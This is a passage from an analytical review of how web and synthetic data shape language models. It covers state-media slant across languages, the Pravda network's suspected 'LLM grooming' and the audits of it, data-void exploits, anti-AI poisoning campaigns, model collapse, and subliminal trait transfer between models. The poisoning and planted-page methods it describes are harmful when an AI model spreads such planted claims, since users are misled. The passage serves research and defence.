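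People who write in Chinese may think better of China than people who write in English. The Llama results suggest that this explains part of the gap, because general Chinese web pages also made answers more favourable. But scripts had a larger effect than unscripted articles on similar topics, so the general tone of the language cannot be the whole explanation. The state also shapes this tone, since censors remove criticism before a crawler can collect it. The team reasonably counts censorship as part of state media control, but this means that the audits of commercial models cannot separate the effect of what the government published from that of what it suppressed.

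Post-training, the instruction tuning and other adjustments that follow pretraining, could also produce a gap. If a company trained its model to be critical of authoritarian governments and the training worked mainly in English, the model's English answers would be harsher even if the Chinese training data were balanced. The same mechanism could explain the correlation with press freedom, but a check in the sixth study weakens this explanation. The pattern remained when Spanish or Chinese replaced English as the language of comparison, except for Claude Sonnet with Chinese. The check doesn't rule the explanation out, because post-training may still work better in all three of these large languages than in Turkmen or Tajik.

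A model could also infer the user's nationality from the language of a question and flatter the user's country. In its simplest form, this should make answers in Norwegian more favourable to Norway and answers in Finnish more favourable to Finland, but the team found no such favouritism in the countries with the freest press. They also asked about the United States and China in each of the 37 languages. If models were merely blander or more polite in languages they handle badly, the answers about those two countries should have followed the same pattern. They generally did not, although answers in the languages of less free countries were somewhat more favourable to China.

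An anonymous referee for Nature objected that the findings were unsurprising, because models reflect their training data and others had already reported differences between languages. The referee also argued that the Llama experiment was unrepresentative, because government text is a small part of a real corpus, where it is mixed with neutral and hostile material. In a published reply, the authors said that government text makes up a fairly large share of the material on the relevant subjects, leaders and institutions. They added that the outcome was not obvious in advance. Models use many of the same weights for every language, and safety training in one language often carries over to others, so one might have expected post-training to cancel the slant. The reply is convincing that the gap was not predictable, but the gap's persistence after post-training does not show what caused it.

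Waight and colleagues accept that "no single piece of evidence is decisive on its own" and argue that state influence best explains the results of all six studies together. That seems right, since the scripts are in an open corpus, commercial models can reproduce them from memory, training a model on them shifts its answers, and the commercial models' answers lean in the expected direction. But it is unknown how much of that lean comes from state media. Measuring this would require a matched control, which only the developers could build.

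Chinese answers are more favourable than English ones, but the English ones may not be neutral. If Chinese scripts also make English answers a little more favourable, as they did in Llama, the gap between the two understates the scripts' total effect. A company could close the gap by translating every question into English without showing the user, but this would leave the scripts' influence on the weights in place.

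### Newer models

The paper's audits used models from 2023 and 2024. Messing (2026), a co-author, reports that the team repeated the main tests on the models available when the paper came out. Every one still gave more pro-government answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English, and the newer models tended to be even more positive in Chinese than the older ones. Across 38 countries, answers in the national language tended to be more favourable where the press was less free, with a correlation of −0.89, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.

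The newer models also completed far more of the test phrases, but they completed more of the ordinary web phrases too. Larger models memorise more of everything, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that the newer models' training data contained more state media.

DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, ranked first of nine for favourability to China in both languages, and its English answers used official expressions such as "whole-process people's democracy". Its developer is subject to Chinese regulation, so the slant may well result from direct control rather than from web text that happened to be in its training data. This case also shows a limit of monitoring models by comparing their answers in two languages, which would not detect a slant that is equally strong in both.

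### Influence without a plan

Waight and colleagues consider state media's influence on language models unintentional so far. By contrast, many researchers suspect the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian sites, of targeting the models. State media can enter a corpus without such targeting. Governments pay for it, so it is usually free to read, while independent newspapers increasingly charge readers and bar crawlers. Governments also repeat their messages in nearly the same words, which makes the wording easier for a model to learn.

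In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) extracted 118 million state media articles from FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two open corpora derived from Common Crawl. They count independent public broadcasters such as the BBC as state media, but use the State Media Monitor database to distinguish them from outlets whose governments control what they publish. Among state media pages in English, the share from controlled outlets rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025.

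Part of the rise comes from a change in labelling. In 2025 the database reclassified the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America, as controlled, and Li and colleagues applied the 2025 labels to every year. With the 2022 labels, the share still rose from 33 to 82 percent. The jump after 2024 came mainly from independent broadcasters disappearing from the crawls, probably because they had opted out, rather than from governments publishing more. State media of both kinds fell from 0.36 to 0.19 percent of all English pages over the whole period. In English, the change therefore affects which governments' media crawlers can still collect more than how much state media models are trained on.

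The volume of such accounts can be very uneven. One comparison of English articles from state-controlled outlets included 215,984 from Russia and 4,066 from Ukraine. On most topics connected with Crimea, 95 to 99 percent of the factual statements the researchers extracted came from the Russian outlets. One Russian outlet wrote that the peninsula had "rejoined Russia", while a Ukrainian one wrote that Russia had annexed it. The comparison leaves out private news organisations, which also cover Crimea in English. In a language with few private outlets, no comparable coverage would offset the imbalance.

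### Why smaller languages are more exposed

Graf and colleagues point out that planted pages have more effect in a language with little text, and the same is true of ordinary government news. If a government publishes 100,000 articles in a language with 50 million pages in a corpus, they make up 0.2 percent of the text. In a language with only 1 million pages, they make up 10 percent. Li and colleagues found differences of about this size. State media supplied 0.2 percent of Chinese pages in FineWeb-2 and 1.0 percent of Russian ones, but a much larger share in several languages with less text. The last column below is the product of the other two.

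| Language | Pages from state media | Of these, from controlled outlets | Controlled outlets' share of all pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% | 10.4% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% | 6.7% |
| Hausa | 7.0% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% | 5.8% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% | 4.4% |

A high share of state media does not by itself indicate propaganda. In Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian, all the state media comes from independent broadcasters. The label "controlled" also needs caution, because it includes Radio Free Asia and Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, which the US government funds and which often report critically on the governments of the places they broadcast to. The Uyghur and Belarusian figures therefore do not measure how much text comes from the Chinese and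 Belarusian governments.

These figures also understate the amount of state media text, because Li and colleagues counted only pages on the outlets' own sites. This explains much of the difference between their 0.2 percent for Chinese and the 1.64 percent that Waight and colleagues found by matching text. If official wording spreads as widely in other languages as it does in Chinese, its share in those languages is also several times higher than the share of pages on official sites.

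A model's exposure to state-controlled media depends on the language of the text as well as the amount. A model draws most heavily on what it learned in the language of the question. If few people speak that language outside one country, hardly any of the text comes from beyond that country's government's control. Models learn Spanish partly from newspapers in some twenty countries, while Turkmen has one national press, which is among the least free in the world.

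A model trained on little text in a language may fall back on what it learned in English, so more exposure doesn't always lead to more influence. Waight and colleagues found signs both of this fallback and of influence growing with exposure when they tested advice on childhood vaccines. They collected the official schedules of 59 countries and asked three models, in each country's main language and without naming a country, at what age a child should receive each dose. The American schedule was the most common answer in every language, and the models gave it 65 to 78 percent of the time. Where the national schedule differed from the American one, GPT-4o gave the national age in an estimated 8 percent of cases for a country with 60 percent of the language's speakers and 16.8 percent for a country with 98 percent.

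A health ministry that never considers language models can still influence their answers in the same way as a propaganda department, and the influence is stronger when the language is spoken mostly in one country. Even then, models usually gave the American answer. A parent who asks in a small language may be more likely to get a foreign schedule than the local one because there is too little local text. No one has measured whether this shortage or the influence of state text has the stronger effect on answers to political questions in the languages with the highest shares of state media. Li and colleagues counted pages but did not train any models on them.

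The researchers tested what happens when a system retrieves state media while answering. They asked four models from 2024 720 questions about 251 disputed territories, in the languages of the countries that claim them. In one arrangement, a question in a given language retrieved articles only from the country associated with that language, which approximates a language in which one state dominates the web. The answers then differed more between languages, and they differed most when the system retrieved the English-language articles that the country produces for foreigners. The researchers' measure of geopolitical bias compares how well answers in different claimants' languages agree with Wikipedia, and it exceeded 100 percent for two of the four models.

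Retrieving from all the claimants' media at once made the answers more consistent across languages, but it also produced the lowest agreement with Wikipedia on who controls each territory. Combining opposing propaganda evidently does not produce an accurate account, although the test somewhat favours Wikipedia because it also uses Wikipedia as the standard of accuracy. The models also had to name one claimant as the owner, whereas a chatbot in normal use could explain that the territory is disputed.

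## Planted propaganda and the dispute over whether it works

State media can influence a model without anyone planning it, so a campaign that publishes millions of pages to influence models should have at least as much effect. The Pravda network is the best-documented example of what looks like such a campaign. Researchers have disagreed since 2025 about whether it works, and their estimates of how often chatbots repeat pro-Kremlin claims range from 5 to 71 percent.

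### Millions of articles and few readers

The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media, pro-Kremlin influencers and officials. It is separate from the older Pravda.ru sites. According to NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), the network began in April 2022 and targets 49 countries in dozens of languages. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, traced it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, estimated that the network publishes 3.6 million articles a year, which it thought was probably an underestimate.

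Hardly anyone reads the network's sites. One of the English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month, compared with 14.4 million for the Russian state broadcaster RT. The network's 67 Telegram channels averaged 43 followers each. The American Sunlight Project concluded that the network was probably meant for language models rather than people, and called the tactic LLM grooming.

That inference is reasonable, but NewsGuard goes too far in calling it confirmed. Kurek, Fellows and colleagues describe it as a hypothesis in *The Pravda Network and its Impacts on Large Language Models*. The network started seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it was probably not set up to target chatbots. Its operators optimise their pages for search engines, which would also make sense if they wanted human visitors. As Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLMs grooming or data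 voids?*, Russian campaigns also tend to exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets. A contractor might therefore publish huge numbers of articles whether or not they had any effect.

NewsGuard also cites a January 2025 talk in Moscow by John Mark Dougan, an American who produces propaganda there. Dougan said that spreading Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". The talk is good evidence that some propagandists want to influence models, but Dougan is known for a different set of fake news sites.

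### One answer in three or one in twenty

NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. Its analysts put each claim to each chatbot as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone trying to produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around the model's safeguards. Of the 450 answers, 33.6 percent repeated the claim, 48.2 percent debunked it and 18.2 percent did neither. Fifty-six answers linked to the network's articles.

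Alyukov and colleagues got a much lower figure in April 2025. They put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern, using four sessions of each chatbot in each city. Of the 416 answers, 21, or 5 percent, supported a false claim. Eight percent of the answers linked to the network, but most of those disputed the claim or called it unverified. Four answers, or 1 percent, used such a link to support a falsehood.

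Much of the gap probably comes from how the two teams worded their questions. NewsGuard asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", and six of the ten chatbots explained a ban that had never happened. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether Zelensky had banned it and requested a yes or no, an explanation and a list of sources. People do ask loaded questions, so NewsGuard's wording isn't unrealistic. But a third of its answers were to someone seeking misinformation, and its headline figure includes them. Neutral wording did not always prevent errors. Four of the ten chatbots accepted a claim that Ukrainian soldiers had burned an effigy of Donald Trump when NewsGuard simply asked if it was true.

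The teams also scored answers differently. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a warning to be cautious. Alyukov and colleagues counted it only if it confirmed the claim. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts, which makes it impossible to tell how much each difference contributed.

Neither audit measured contamination of training data, because most of the chatbots could search the web. One article that chatbots cited about the effigy was dated 20 February 2025, and NewsGuard published its audit on 6 March. Two weeks is too short for the article to have reached the models through training. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) is one of several sources that turned the finding into a claim about training. NewsGuard encouraged this by referring to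 chatbots' "retrieved data" at the start of its report and to the saturation of training data later on.

In the study by Alyukov and colleagues, Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported false claims but never linked to the network, which does not fit a simple explanation based on search. Gemini may have relied on other pages, hallucinated, or learned the claims in training. Alyukov and colleagues consider hallucination unlikely, partly because several chatbots made the same errors. But a yes-or-no question already contains the claim, so two chatbots can both say yes without sharing a source.

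### Data voids

Alyukov and colleagues attribute most of the links they found to data voids, topics on which little reliable text exists. A chatbot that searches for such a topic may find only unreliable pages. None of the 96 answers to general questions, such as whether NATO forces were fighting in Ukraine, linked to the network. Links appeared in 14 of the 160 answers to questions adapted from NewsGuard's, and in 20 of the 160 answers to questions built around details found only in the network's own stories, such as 13 Pentagon-run laboratories in Armenia. Copilot gave 28 of these 34 answers, so the choice of chatbot mattered at least as much as the topic.

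They argue that successful grooming would have produced links in response to all kinds of questions, but this doesn't follow. A planted claim competes with accurate text in a search engine, and probably in training too, so in both cases it should have the most effect where accurate text is scarce. The pattern is what one would expect if grooming worked only in these data voids.

A campaign can also fill a data void on purpose. Alyukov and colleagues doubt that this network does, because it translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not Western media have covered the subject. But anyone who publishes millions of articles will fill many voids without targeting them. The two explanations are compatible, because grooming is what a publisher is trying to do and a data void helps it succeed. According to Riddle, a website that publishes analysis of Russia, the two audits don't contradict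 each other either.

In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) tested how much text it takes to exploit a data void. They set up 56 voids, published one page for each, and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro questions containing the relevant terms. Material from the page, or a link to it, appeared in 31 percent of the conditions tested. The figure was 42.3 percent when the page was on an established site or on a new one they had submitted to search engines. The chatbots attached a warning to only 26.8 percent of the answers that used or cited a planted page, and sceptical wording helped only slightly.

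A single page can therefore be enough for retrieval if nothing else covers the topic. The network's enormous output may be useful mainly because it covers many obscure subjects, rather than because it repeats any one claim. Repetition matters much more in training than in retrieval. The experiment deliberately excluded training and assumed that something had already prompted the user to search for the planted term, though prompting that search is often the harder task.

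### Later audits

Newer audits vary as widely as the first two, again largely because their questions differed. In July 2026 the British think tank Demos published a study of 3,000 answers that five models gave about claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian organisation under EU sanctions. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, about one answer in six supported or amplified a claim, 31 percent used the claims without mentioning their origin, and 52 percent refuted them.

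The highest figures come from GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). GDI, an organisation that rates disinformation risk, asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large only about topics that pro-Kremlin sites promoted and mainstream media had barely covered. Claude repeated contested or false claims in 70 percent of its answers and Mistral in 71 percent. An answer could count as repeating a claim even if it attributed the claim to the Russian defence ministry and added that nobody had confirmed it. Claude presented the claim as true in 28 percent of the answers that repeated it, or about 20 percent of all its answers. Mistral did so in 48 percent of the answers that repeated it, or about 34 percent of all its answers.

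A model can also give very different answers to the same question. GDI asked Mistral eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. Some answers said there was no evidence, some reported the Russian claim with or without a warning, and some stated it as fact. An audit that asks each question once could record any of these.

The largest audit is Greene and Shapiro's *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, published in December 2026. Their software generated 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and from ordinary news about Ukraine, put them to five models and collected nearly 90,000 answers. Fewer than 10 percent of the answers to questions about propaganda themes agreed with the propaganda, and the rate was lower for ordinary questions. When the models presented a Kremlin view, they challenged it more than half the time.

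| Audit | What the questions were about | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 false claims from the Pravda network, in three wordings | 450 | 33.6% repeated the claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues, October 2025 | 13 claims, from widely debunked to very obscure | 416 | 5% supported the claim |
| Demos, July 2026 | Claims by one sanctioned Russian organisation | 3,000 | About 17% supported the claim |
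| GDI, October 2026 | Topics with almost no mainstream coverage | 256 | 70–71% repeated the claim, and 20–34% presented it as true |
| Greene and Shapiro, December 2026 | Propaganda themes and ordinary news | Nearly 90,000 | Under 10% agreed with the propaganda |

Greene and Shapiro say that earlier work overstated the problem mainly because its samples were too small. A small sample makes an estimate less certain, but it's as likely to push the estimate down as up. The earlier rates were probably high because auditors had picked difficult questions. Greene and Shapiro avoid this by sampling questions automatically from a wide range of material, which is a greater strength of their study than its size. Their result is the best guide to what someone asking about the war is likely to see, while GDI's is a better guide to the worst case.

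Other audits measure something else. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute, reports that most answers about international conflicts cited propaganda aligned with the interests of US adversaries, but an answer can cite a source to dispute it. The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026) concerns access to openly state-run outlets, which requires no planting. The table also cannot show a trend, because no two of its audits used both the same questions and the same models.

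A test in the GDI study comes closest to separating the effect of a model's search results from the effect of its training data. GDI blocked 191 pro-Kremlin sites from Claude's searches. Those sites appeared in the searches for 30 of 34 answers without the block and for only one with it. Yet the number of answers that agreed with the claim was similar, 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. Other sites may have carried the same claims, or the wording of the questions may have been enough to suggest them. The claims could also have been in the model's weights, but that is unlikely for events as recent as the reported capture of Volnoye in July 2026. With 34 answers, the test could have missed a moderate effect.

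What a model learned in training can affect how it responds to propaganda. *Friend or Foe?* (2026) compared open models that developers had adapted for Ukrainian or Russian users. When the questions were in Russian, the Ukrainian-oriented model resisted Russian disinformation least and the Russian-oriented one rejected it most strongly. The study attributes this more to the mix of text and languages in training and the format of the prompts than to which country's users each model was adapted for. Determining whether planted pages contributed to such a difference requires evidence from the training data.

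### Forty thousand pages in the archive

The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), part of the Atlantic Council think tank, searched Common Crawl for the network's articles. In *Pravda in the pipeline* (April 2026), DFRLab reports that the number from the English-language site rose from 37 in November 2024 to roughly 40,000 a year later. DFRLab thinks the increase is partly due to the site's sitemap, a published list of its pages that helps crawlers find them.

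Common Crawl collects about 2 billion pages a month, so even if all 40,000 pages were in one monthly instalment, they would make up only 0.002 percent of it. The Olmo 3 corpus, which stops at December 2024, can contain very little from this site. A later corpus could have more, but filtering would remove most of the pages. The Olmo 3 team kept about 4 percent of its crawled documents after filtering and removing duplicates, and at that rate about 1,500 of the 40,000 pages would remain.

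NewsGuard has identified 207 false claims on the network, so even if every page contained one, 1,500 pages would average only about seven per claim. Researchers have used far more, thousands of documents, to plant a fact or shift a preference. Seven pages might still matter for a claim that almost nobody else has written about, and versions in other languages would add to the total. These estimates are rough, but they suggest that the English pages archived by late 2025 were too few to have much effect on well-covered subjects.

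DFRLab draws a stronger conclusion, that training data has "already been compromised", and cites the experiment in which 250 documents were enough to corrupt a model. But the documents in that experiment planted a backdoor rather than a false claim. DFRLab also acknowledges that a page in Common Crawl may never reach a model.

DFRLab ran memorisation tests on Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model from Meta without instruction tuning. The model's training data ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles, so the tests could not show whether models have learned from them. The 40,000 pages are evidence that the text is available to developers, but they do not show that it has changed any model's answers.

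The tests did find other propaganda. Given the first sentence of a January 2023 RT article about supposed American biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine, the model completed the rest almost word for word. Common Crawl had saved the article at least 17 times that year. This is strong evidence that the article was in the training data, but reciting a text is different from asserting its claims when asked a question. RT also has millions of readers, and other sites may have copied the article, so the result is weak evidence that a network without readers can do the same.

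Two operations left little or no trace in the model. Common Crawl had saved nearly 10,000 pages of Reliable Russian News, a site belonging to the Russian campaign Doppelgänger, but the model could not complete its articles. Glassbridge is a group of Chinese public relations firms that distribute state media under other names. Its sites load their articles with scripts, so Common Crawl had saved the pages without the article text. The firms also circulated press releases in ordinary page code, and the model could reproduce one about a Chinese documentary on the Iraq war almost verbatim.

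DFRLab takes the Doppelgänger result as evidence that pages in the archive do not always reach the model. That may be right, but a model can also learn from a page without being able to recite it. Bergmanis and colleagues gave their 30-billion-parameter TildeOpen model the first halves of 965 documents from its training data. Only 51 of its continuations overlapped substantially in wording with the original, and most of those were translations or computer code. One of the exceptions was an Estonian medical text that appeared several times in the corpus. Llama is much larger and probably memorises more, but its failure to reproduce a document is still weak evidence that the document was absent from its training data.

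Propaganda can also reach a corpus through other sites that cite it. DFRLab and the Finnish company CheckFirst reported in *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) that Wikipedia articles and notes on X cited the Pravda network. Excluding the network's own sites from a corpus would not remove any claims that Wikipedia articles had taken from them.

### Opponents of AI who poison data

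In 2026 opponents of AI began trying to corrupt training data in protest. Poison Fountain, a project that started in January, aims to damage AI models. It asks website owners to add links that lead companies' crawlers to corrupted material, including computer code with subtle logical errors, according to SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data*. A source told The Register that the project's members work for major American AI companies, Futurism reports.

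A larger group gathers on r/poisonai, a Reddit forum that began in January 2026 and had 46,000 followers by August. Its members post absurd stories in the hope that AI systems will repeat them. In June, DuckDuckGo's AI search summary repeated one of these stories and stated that President Trump had died of rabies. The posts said he had caught it from a bite by Vice President Vance. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) quotes one of the posts, which gives the date of death as 7 June, and reports that the summary now appears to be correct.

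This was almost certainly another effect on search. *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI* (Dellinger, 2026) reported the false summary on 25 June, 18 days after the supposed death. DuckDuckGo was using existing models from Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI. Dellinger suspects the system made the error worse by inventing connections between sources. The error affected real users, but DuckDuckGo could correct it without retraining any model.

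No report on either campaign identifies a trained model that the campaign has changed. Text that first appeared in January 2026 may be too recent to have had a visible effect. Even later, outsiders without a matched control would find it hard to attribute a slight rise in coding mistakes to Poison Fountain.

There are reasons to expect a small effect. SC Media says the project was inspired by research in which small amounts of malicious data seriously impaired a model, but the experiments that used the least malicious data planted backdoors. Faulty code would also be vastly outnumbered by working code. If the errors are unrelated, Krestnikov's results with mathematical problems suggest that a model is less likely to adopt them than a single error repeated consistently. The posts about rabies do share one story, but reliable reports about a sitting president are plentiful.

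Both campaigns also recruit in public, so a developer can find the forum and some of the links and exclude them from the next corpus. However, forum members can repeat the same stories elsewhere. Reddit has taken no action against r/poisonai because it considers the content obvious satire. Human readers may recognise it as such, but a copy of a post in a training corpus might not include the forum's name, which makes the joke clear.

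## Errors and biases that models pass on to later models

People wrote or planned most of the false text described so far. Language models also make errors, and later models can train on those errors once they are on the web. Developers also train models on model output deliberately, either as synthetic text or through distillation, where a small model learns from a larger one's answers.

### How rare information disappears

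A model can lose information without learning anything false. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues described what they call model collapse, in which the output of each generation of models pollutes the training data of the next. Models first lose the rare parts of the original data, and later their output has little variety and little resemblance to what people wrote.

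The simplest case is a "model" that is only a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and variance σ² (a measure of its spread). Draw n numbers from it, fit a new normal distribution to those numbers, draw n numbers from the new one, and repeat. Maximum likelihood, the standard fitting method, sets the new variance v to the average squared distance of the numbers from their own mean, x̄:

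v = (1/n) Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

The numbers lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one:

Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² = Σ(xᵢ − μ)² − n(x̄ − μ)²

On average, the first term on the right is nσ². The second is σ², because the mean of n numbers has a variance of σ²/n. The expected value of v is therefore σ²(n − 1)/n, or σ²(1 − 1/n). Every later round multiplies the expected variance by the same factor, so after t rounds it is:

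E[v after t rounds] = σ²(1 − 1/n)^t

With 100 numbers per round, each round removes 1 percent of the remaining expected variance, so about 37 percent is left after 100 rounds. With a million numbers per round, 99.99 percent would be left after 100 rounds.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects the bias and keeps the expected variance at σ². Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance still goes to zero with this corrected estimate. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, but a 50 percent rise followed by a 50 percent fall leaves only 75 percent of the original. The variance therefore shrinks in most runs, while a few runs with very large variance keep the average at σ². With n = 100, the median run keeps about 36 percent of its variance after 100 rounds.

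In *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) calculated how quickly a similar process loses words. Their model records only how often each word occurs, and each round generates a new corpus from those frequencies. A word missing from one round's corpus cannot reappear in later ones. By their formula, a word that occurs once in the original corpus has at least a 16 percent chance of surviving ten rounds, and a word that occurs ten times has at least an 82 percent chance. They conclude that common words in a large corpus would take a very long time to disappear. The same reasoning suggests that facts about a rare disease would disappear long before facts about a common one, although a language model is far more complicated than a list of word frequencies.

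Shumailov and colleagues also tested a real language model, Meta's OPT with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a replacement dataset of the same size, fine-tuned the next model on that, and repeated the process for several generations. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. The model trained on the real articles scored 34, and training on generated text raised the score by 20 to 28 points. When they kept a random 10 percent of the original articles in each round, performance worsened only slightly. The model was already weak before any recycling, and described a church from the late 19th century as "18th century".

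### Whether keeping human text prevents collapse

Developers normally keep their old data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) pretrained small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on a collection of simple children's stories. In each later round, they either replaced the data with the previous model's output or added that output to all the earlier data. The models became steadily worse at predicting held-out stories when the data was replaced, but stayed as good or improved slightly when it accumulated.

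A simplified mathematical model explains the difference. If each round's new data replace the old, every round adds the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. If the new data are added to the old, round i adds error in proportion to 1/i², because the new data are a shrinking share of the whole. The total then stays below 1.65 times the first round's error. The original data therefore matter more than the size of the corpus. When the team trained models on ever larger but entirely synthetic datasets, the models still got worse, though more slowly.

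GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "original" stories, so the experiment provides little evidence about what happens to the variety in human writing. In a similar test with pictures of faces, accumulation slowed the decline but did not stop it, and details such as glasses disappeared.

Part of the remaining dispute is about what counts as collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use the word for error that keeps growing, while others use it whenever synthetic text makes a model worse than it would otherwise have been. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites evidence that accumulating synthetic data leaves a model worse than one trained only on real data. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1 percent synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. Both results are consistent with the finding that the error stays bounded, since a model can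 stop improving without getting steadily worse.

By 2026, researchers broadly agreed on the extremes. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls collapse inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, and cites a proof that a high enough share of real data keeps training stable. It also mentions evidence that checking synthetic data well enough can reduce the damage. According to *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026), the outcome also depends on the first model's quality and how the amount of data changes over time. Most research has studied training on synthetic data alone, as *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) notes, although corpora used in practice contain both real and synthetic data.

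A sudden collapse of commercial models therefore looks unlikely while developers keep their older crawls. But those crawls protect only the subjects they cover. A drug approved this year has no archive of earlier human writing, so if models write most of the pages about it, the training data on that drug could resemble the synthetic-only case. None of these experiments varied the mix of human and synthetic text by subject.

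Nobody knows precisely how much of the text on the web is machine-written. In 2025 the marketing company Graphite ran 65,000 English articles from Common Crawl through a detector, which labelled about half of the most recent ones as mostly AI-written. Detectors make mistakes, and the count does not show how many of these articles would pass the filters developers apply to training data. Machine translation is an older source of machine-written text. Brian Thompson and colleagues reported in 2024 that 57 percent of the sentences in a large web collection existed in at least three languages, which they took as a sign of machine translation. The collection contained only sentences with translations, so the figure does not apply to the whole web.

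### Errors that return to the web

Studies of collapse usually treat the original data as correct and measure how much of it survives. Errors can also survive, and a well-documented example is the meaningless phrase "vegetative electron microscopy". In 2025, Aaron Snoswell and colleagues at Queensland University of Technology traced it to 1950s articles in the journal Bacteriological Reviews, where digitisation had joined "vegetative" in one column of print to "electron microscopy" in the next. The phrase appeared again in Iranian papers in 2017 and 2019, probably through mistranslation, because the Persian words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot.

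In memorisation tests by Snoswell and colleagues, GPT-3 completed passages from the old articles with the nonsense phrase, while the earlier GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The researchers thought the phrase had most likely entered the training data through Common Crawl. By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing it.

The least certain step in this account is whether models put the error back on the web. Some of those authors may have used a chatbot, but others may have made the translation mistake themselves. The case is also unusually easy to trace, since hardly anyone would write the phrase by chance. If a model gave a slightly wrong drug dose and people copied it onto other pages, the error would be harder to trace, because a search for the number would also find pages that correctly give it for other drugs.

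Translation systems may pass errors to later systems through small-language editions of Wikipedia. MIT Technology Review reported in 2025 that people who did not speak Greenlandic had written almost all the articles in the Greenlandic edition, many of them with machine translation. Volunteers on four African-language editions estimated that 40 to 60 percent of their articles were uncorrected machine translations. Wikipedia is one of the few large collections of text in many such languages, so developers of translation systems rely on it, and one system's mistake can become a training example for the next. These volunteer estimates don't measure how much worse later systems became.

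Developers can also recycle errors without using the web, by having a model rewrite pages that contain them. The rewritten pages have different wording, so software that removes duplicates may treat them as separate documents.

### Traits in text that does not mention them

Model-written text can also influence a later model through patterns that no reader would recognise as a claim. In subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025, a "teacher" model passes a trait to a "student" model through such patterns. Clarke and colleagues used it to make a model answer in German. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual experiment. Researchers instruct the teacher to love cats and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything else, then fine-tune the student on 10,000 of the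 remaining lists. In some cases, the student then names the cat as its favourite animal far more often than before.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for how the student acquires the teacher's preference for cats. The instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal numbers in a consistent direction, which slightly changes the lists it writes. Training on those lists shifts the student's internal numbers in a similar direction, which makes the student favour cats too. Removing the shift from the teacher while it wrote the lists prevented nearly all the transfer. Undoing the shift in the trained student removed more than half of the acquired preference.

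The effect can be fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on the settings of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights. In one series, an unmodified model mentioned wolves in 8.9 percent of its answers, while the trained students did so in 1.0 to 50.4 percent, depending on the size of the add-on. The effect mostly vanished if the standing instructions at the top of the prompt differed between training and testing. It also vanished when they trained all the weights, so they called it an artefact of LoRA.

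That conclusion was too strong, because Tang, Anand and Paulo obtained the effect while training all the weights of a small model (*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, 2026). They also tested the suggestion from earlier results that teacher and student must be the same model. They compared each student with controls trained on lists from an unbiased teacher, and counted the students whose preference was stronger than every control's.

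| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order of data | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

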